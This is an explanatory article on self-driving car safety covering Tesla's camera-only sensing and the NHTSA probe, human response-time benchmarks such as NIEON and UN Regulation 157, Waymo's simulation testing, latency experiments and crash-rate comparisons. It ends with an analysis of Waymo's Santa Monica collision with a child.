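Physics supports the argument for combining different types of sensor more strongly than mileage does. If two sensors were each blind 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would be blind at once only 0.01% of the time. Several forward-facing cameras don't offer that protection against a low sun, which can blind them all together but doesn't affect a radar beside them. InsideEVs, a car news site, makes a similar point about Tesla's lack of redundancy. Combining sensor types helps less in a snowstorm,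 because snow can cover every sensor on the car.

Radar would plausibly have helped in the Tesla crashes where FSD missed a vehicle ahead, since cars and lorries reflect radio waves strongly and fog hardly weakens the signal. It is much less certain that radar would have saved the pedestrian, because it often cannot distinguish a person from other objects.

There are also serious arguments for driving with cameras alone. People drive mainly by sight, and road signs, lane markings and brake lights are designed to be seen. Every extra kind of sensor adds cost, another surface to clean and another stream of data to synchronise. Combining sensors can also introduce new errors. In tests by Shahriar and colleagues, a lidar frame that arrived late ruined the detection of cars. A car also needs a rule for deciding which sensor to trust when two disagree, and a bad rule can make it miss a hazard or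 stop needlessly.

In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla also says its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. That is about 206 million miles a day, roughly as much as Waymo's cars have driven autonomously in total. The figure covers Tesla's whole fleet, so it appears to include ordinary human driving. Those miles can supply rare examples for training, but they are not a test of what FSD does when its cameras are impaired and nobody takes over.

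Tesla uses a technique it calls direct photon counting to counter glare. In April 2025, Tesla described it as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras, according to NHTSA's closing report on the preliminary evaluation. The name suggests that the neural network receives the sensor's raw brightness readings instead of a finished picture.

A raw 12-bit reading distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness, while an ordinary 8-bit picture has 256. An even conversion merges every 16 neighbouring raw levels into one, which can erase the faint outline of a pedestrian against a bright road. Skipping the conversion could help by preserving the outline and saving some image-processing time.

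However, raw readings cannot restore detail that a full pixel never recorded, and a dense dust cloud blocks light before it reaches the camera. The word "eliminates" is therefore too strong for the worst glare, and the technique helps little against thick fog or mud. Tesla has not published tests showing how much it helps in practice. NHTSA has asked for these tests and for an assessment of whether the technique would have improved detection in each crash.

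NHTSA is also pursuing a document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) links the request directly to the decision to remove radar. The title is suggestive, but without the contents we can't tell whether the document describes test results or one team's opinion.

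Comparing Tesla's own cars with and without radar, in the same fog and low sun, would address the dispute more directly than comparing Tesla's safety record with Waymo's. The Waymo comparison would not settle it, because a Tesla driver is supposed to step in when the cameras fail and a Waymo taxi has no driver. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, and for comparisons between the versions. Tesla's answer was due on 23 September 2026.

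## What delay does to crash risk

Comparing a self-driving car's reactions with a human driver's, as manufacturers often do, requires care because a person's response time depends on how surprising an event is, where the person is looking and how quickly the danger grows.

### Why people have no single response time

In 2000, the researcher Marc Green proposed standard response times for drivers: 0.7 to 0.75 s for expected events, 1.25 s for unexpected but common ones such as brake lights, and 1.5 s for surprise intrusions. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that fixed figures like these cannot work. It compares four simulator studies in which the vehicle ahead braked without warning. Average response times ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 s.

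| Initial gap to the vehicle ahead | How hard it braked | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 5.9 m/s² | 1.04 s |
| 1.5 s (truck drivers) | 3.4 m/s² | 1.82 s |
| 1.5 s | 5.0 m/s² | 2.18 s |
| 2.5 s | 5.4 m/s² | 3.16 s |

The slowest group probably saw the brake lights as soon as the others did. But these drivers were 2.5 s behind, so the danger built up slowly and they had less need to brake at once. An earlier analysis of many such experiments found that the initial gap explained 88% of the variation in average response time between experiments.

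Measured reaction time also depends on what the driver expects. A driver approaching a red light expects the car in front to brake, and may already be slowing down when its brake lights come on. On an otherwise empty motorway, the same lights are a surprise. Timing both drivers from the moment the lights come on would therefore measure two different things.

Drivers in head-on conflicts often wait before they act, according to *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026). Waiting can be sensible, because an oncoming car that has drifted over the centre line may steer back, and an early swerve could put both cars on the same side again. A simple reaction-time measurement would record this wait as a slow reaction.

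### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Waymo uses a model driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents someone who is sober, awake and already looking at the danger. Its response time depends on how fast the evidence of danger builds up.

Engström and colleagues derived the rule from video of real rear-end crashes and near-crashes in a large US study of everyday driving. They measured time from the first surprising evidence, such as unexpected brake lights. They then marked the moment when the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's view at 0.05 radians a second, which they took as the point when the driver could be certain that the gap was closing. A car 1.8 m wide reaches that rate when it is 20 m away if the gap is closing at 40 km/h, or 10 m away if it is closing at 10 km/h.

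They call the interval between the two moments the ramp-up time. The best straight-line fit was

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The model driver responds in 0.63 s when the danger is obvious at once and in 1.57 s when the evidence takes 2 s to build up. At 50 km/h, the car travels 13 m farther during the longer response before it starts to brake. In three of the four simulator studies, the rule's predictions were within about 0.3 s of the average response time, but it predicted 2.36 s for the slowest group, which took 3.16 s.

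The rule is less certain for individual events. It is based on only 36 events, and ramp-up time explains only about 30% of the variation in response time. All 36 were rear-end conflicts, so applying the rule to a child running into the road requires someone to judge when the child's movement first became surprising and when the danger became certain. Engström and colleagues also excluded five events in which the driver never responded. That is reasonable for a model of good driving, but it makes the model a poor description of average driving.

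These measurements end when the car begins to slow, so 0.63 s includes moving the foot to the pedal and any delay in the brakes. Most published latencies for self-driving cars exclude brake delay. Sony Honda Mobility's system takes 296 ms from camera shutter to plan. With an average wait of 50 ms for the next pass and the 200 ms brake delay that Pan and colleagues assumed, the total is about 550 ms, only slightly faster than the model driver in a sudden conflict. If the software also needs two more passes to confirm the hazard, the total rises to about 750 ms and the attentive human is faster.

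### The model driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, uses a simpler model of a careful and competent driver to judge which collisions are preventable. When another car cuts in, the model driver starts to assess the risk once that car has moved 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The assessment takes 0.4 s, and the driver needs another 0.75 s to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²).

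Suppose the car cutting in is 36 km/h slower. The model driver closes 11.5 m of the gap before braking begins and another 9.5 m while braking, so it needs a gap of at least about 21 m to avoid a collision. A self-driving car that started braking after 0.5 s and braked in the same way would need about 14.5 m.

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that NIEON uses a similar braking pattern, with force rising at a constant rate to a maximum. The main difference is that the regulation's driver always takes 1.15 s to start braking, while NIEON's time varies with the ramp-up time and is 1.15 s only when the ramp-up time is about 1.1 s. The fixed time is easier for a regulator to check, but it is probably too lenient for sudden conflicts and too strict for gradual ones.

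### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Before starting driverless service in a new area, Waymo compares its software with NIEON in simulated emergencies. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests for San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests used more than 13,000 scenarios, each beginning with another road user doing something surprising, such as running a red light or jumping from the back of a delivery truck. Just under half involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

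Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON in every group, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury, so good results with cars could not make up for bad ones with cyclists. Waymo also gave NIEON a shorter response time in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which made those tests harder to pass.

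NIEON is a demanding benchmark in some respects. It assumes a driver who always watches the road, which no real driver does. The simulation also runs braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best result for NIEON, whereas a person has to choose one maneuver in advance.

A simulator can pause the virtual world while the software runs, which would hide any delay. To prevent that, Waymo's tests give every program its 95th-percentile running time, which it exceeds on only one frame in twenty on the road. This overstates the delay on a typical frame, because the programs rarely all run that slowly at once. But it leaves out the slowest frames, the worst of which took almost twice the 95th-percentile time on He and Shi's Autoware car.

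Most scenarios used sensor data that Waymo had recorded on a test track, so the software had to handle realistic noise. The team also repeated about 70 scenarios on a track using soft mannequins, to check that the simulator predicted at least as many collisions as occurred on the track.

Waymo's software passed in San Francisco and Phoenix, though Kusano and colleagues do not publish the scores for each group. The team also reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when test drivers had taken over. About a quarter were of a kind that the scenario library did not yet cover, so the team added scenarios for them.

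The pass mark does not account for some risks that matter for a car that brakes quickly. The collision count excludes cases in which another vehicle hits the Waymo car only from behind, although the serious-injury count includes them. Neither count covers secondary crashes that an emergency stop might cause. The tests also exclude sensor failures, although Waymo repeated the whole set with simulated light fog. Because each scenario starts with a surprise, the tests provide little evidence about whether the car could have avoided the emergency by slowing down earlier.

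The scores can be hard to interpret because the benchmark partly depends on the software under test. After one update, the software braked earlier and harder for some crossing pedestrians, whom the old version had passed closely while braking lightly. As a result, the new version had more simulated collisions, but only one more than the old version once Waymo allowed for NIEON's performance. The change in the car's driving had altered when NIEON started to react.

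Waymo has published clearer numbers from simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. According to The Robot Report, NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, prevented 62% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. An attentive human would therefore have avoided most of these crashes, and the software's advantage over such a driver is much smaller than its advantage over the people who crashed.

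### Adding delay until the car crashes

None of these tests varied latency alone. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) tried this in the CARLA driving simulator. Their car had one forward camera and a neural network that turned each image directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. They delayed each new command by a set time, during which the car kept following the previous one.

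Four versions of the network each drove 12 runs through two simulated towns, with traffic ranging from none to fairly busy. With up to 100 ms of added delay, 92 to 100% of the runs reached the end of the route and 0 to 25% had a collision. At 150 ms, collisions rose sharply. At 200 ms, only 0 to 8% of the runs reached the end and 83 to 100% had a collision.

Each version had only 12 runs, so a single run shifts the result by about 8 percentage points and the exact percentages mean little. Still, the collapse is far too large to be chance. Poor steering seems to have caused it at least as much as late braking. When the delay for one version rose from 100 to 150 ms, the car went from crossing lane markings about 10 times per route on average to 67 times, although 11 of the 12 runs still finished.

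A simple model explains why steering can fail so suddenly. Suppose a controller tries to correct the car's position in the lane at a rate proportional to the error, but measures the error a little late. By the time a correction takes effect, the car may already have crossed the middle of the lane, so the correction pushes it farther out on the other side. The swings grow instead of dying away when

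correction rate × delay > π/2 (about 1.57)

A controller with a correction rate of 10 per second becomes unstable at a delay of 157 ms. One with a rate of 4 per second stays stable up to 393 ms, but takes longer to return to the middle of the lane. Real steering is more complicated, but it has the same trade-off. The threshold near 150 ms is therefore specific to this network and the way it steers. It also depends on speed, because a faster car drifts farther during the same delay, but Weng and Yun do not report the speed.

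For delays of 100 ms or more, Weng and Yun also set the interval between commands equal to the delay, so a longer delay meant less frequent commands. At 200 ms, the network issued only five commands a second. Each was 200 ms old when it took effect and stayed in force for another 200 ms, so the car was steering by images up to 400 ms old, compared with up to 200 ms in the 100 ms test.

A production car with 300 ms of latency can still drive smoothly by repeatedly planning a path rather than a single steering command. Sony Honda Mobility's system does this, starting a new pass every 100 ms. A fast controller can follow such a path even when it is slightly old, as in Wang and colleagues' simulations with DIVA. But the full delay still adds to the car's reaction time when a child steps into the road.

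Weng and Yun also found that slower image processing can be safer. With small images and a 50 ms delay, the car ran 42 red lights in 12 runs. With full-size images and a 100 ms delay, it ran 14, because traffic lights are small and detecting them takes the extra detail. Switching to full-size images only near traffic lights gave 15 red-light violations and no collisions. One fixed setting had collisions in two runs and the other in one, so the difference is too small to prove that switching prevents collisions. The switching program also had the locations of the traffic lights, as a car with a detailed map would.

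### What crash records show

The best independent comparison on real roads comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police.

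IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, against a comparison group that drove about 222 billion miles. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200. Allowing for chance, the 68% reduction could be between roughly 59 and 75%, so it is much too large to be luck.

| Comparison per mile | Waymo relative to human drivers |
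|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Crashes with an injury | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |

The hardest part was deciding which crashes to count, because companies have had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, whereas people often don't report real damage. Waymo estimates that 41% of its federally reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes that happened across all companies with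 the automation switched on.

That judgement could be wrong in either direction. If the researchers had wrongly excluded 20 of Waymo's driverless crashes, its advantage would fall from 68% to 58%. But people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. The human total includes only crashes in police records, so it is too low and Waymo's true advantage may be larger. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may also explain the smaller gap in San Francisco.

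The comparison group is not a perfect match either. It covers the same areas and years, but Waymo itself argues that driving through a nightlife district at 2 a.m. is very different from commuting on a Tuesday morning. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) adds that robotaxis should be compared with newer cars, which have better driver assistance than the average car on the road. Correcting for these differences could change the size of the gap but is unlikely to eliminate it. The result applies only to Waymo, because the other companies do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

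The 91% reduction in hitting other vehicles from behind, the type of crash where a late response matters most, could come from constant attention rather than faster reactions. Engström and colleagues had to exclude 14 of the 60 rear-end events they examined closely because the driver had looked away. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 m during a two-second glance at a phone, while cutting its latency by 100 ms makes it respond only 1.4 m sooner. A computer that never looks away would have far fewer such crashes even if it reacted no faster than an attentive person.

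Crash risk also depends on speed and following distance. A car following 2 s behind another can avoid a rear-end crash despite a latency that would cause one at 0.5 s. In its 2020 analysis *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, IIHS estimated that better perception and freedom from incapacitation would prevent only about a third of crashes. To avoid the rest, self-driving cars would have to drive more cautiously, even when that is slower and less convenient.

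Crash totals combine all these effects, so they cannot show how many crashes Waymo's latency prevents or causes. Individual cases can sometimes show more. In Tempe, investigators could place Uber's one-second braking pause within the last moments before the impact, but the length of the delay in Tesla's low-visibility crashes is still unknown. Waymo could measure latency's effect on crashes fairly directly by rerunning its 13,000 scenarios with, say, 100 ms of extra delay and everything else unchanged.

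### The collision in Santa Monica

Waymo's collision with a nine-year-old girl in January 2026 shows how much the choice of speed can matter. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo says that, based on its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

If both drivers approached at 17 mph and braked at 7 m/s², the two impact speeds imply that the Waymo car started braking about 3.6 m before the point of impact and the modelled human about 1.3 m before it. A car at 17 mph covers that 2.3 m difference in 0.3 s. So most of the claimed benefit could come from reacting 0.3 s sooner, although Waymo has not said how hard its model driver braked.

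The girl had also nearly cleared the car's path. She crossed from the car's left, and according to the NTSB, the car hit her near its front-right headlight. If she was running at 3 m/s, another 0.2 s would have taken her 0.6 m farther, which might have been enough for the car to miss her. Earlier braking would have slowed the car and given her that extra time.

The modelled figure has weaknesses. Waymo produced it with its own model and has not published the calculation, including the moment at which the girl's movement counted as surprising. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that Waymo used an earlier model than its current one. That model was probably NIEON, whose basic timing rule comes from rear-end conflicts. However, the comparison is generous to people in one respect, because many real drivers would have been less attentive than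 the model.

A more serious objection is that a careful driver might not have been going 17 mph. On 28 January, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school.

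The car was well below the 25 mph speed limit at the point of impact, but it had left a 15 mph school zone only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. It could still have obeyed the lower limit, because gentle acceleration of about 0.7 m/s² could have taken it from exactly 15 mph at the edge of the zone to 17 mph before it braked. The NTSB's account does not give the car's speed inside the zone, and NHTSA is examining whether the car kept to the posted limits.

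Those 2 mph could have decided whether the car hit her. Under constant braking, every metre takes the same amount off the square of the speed. The distance that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would therefore have stopped it completely from

√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

This is true regardless of how hard the car braked. At 15 mph, it would have stopped short of the girl even if it had started braking at the same spot, and it would have started slightly farther from her because it would have traveled less distance while reacting.

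The model human driver would have avoided the collision by approaching at 13 mph or less, assuming a response time of 0.63 s and braking at 7 m/s². Assuming a response time of 1 s instead barely changes that speed, because the girl would then have had to come into view farther away for the impact to be at 14 mph. Driving 4 mph slower could therefore have made up for a person reacting 0.3 s later than the computer.

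It is unclear whether a careful driver would have chosen 13 mph. A queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time is an obvious place for a child to step out, and the large SUV hid the gap the girl came through. But 13 mph is about half the legal limit on that stretch, and many drivers would have gone faster than 17. She got out on the far side of her car, so an approaching driver may have had no warning beyond the general risk of children near a school at drop-off.

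NIEON cannot be used to answer this question, because it models only how soon a person reacts once a conflict has begun. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a successor called ReD (Reference Driver), which can also model a driver who anticipates danger and slows down early (Waymo, 2026). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The model repeatedly simulates several ways the next few seconds might go, normally assuming that others will follow the rules. When events no longer fit the current plan, evidence against it builds up until the model makes a new one. Moving a foot between the pedals takes another 0.2 s.

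Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match how humans respond to a braking vehicle ahead and to an oncoming car that crosses into their lane. They then tested it, with the same settings, on a car that fails to give way at a junction. All three situations involve other vehicles, so they offer little evidence on how well the model predicts a driver's caution near children. Waymo's announcement does not apply ReD to Santa Monica. Doing so would require starting well before the girl appeared, so that the model could set the driver's speed past the school.
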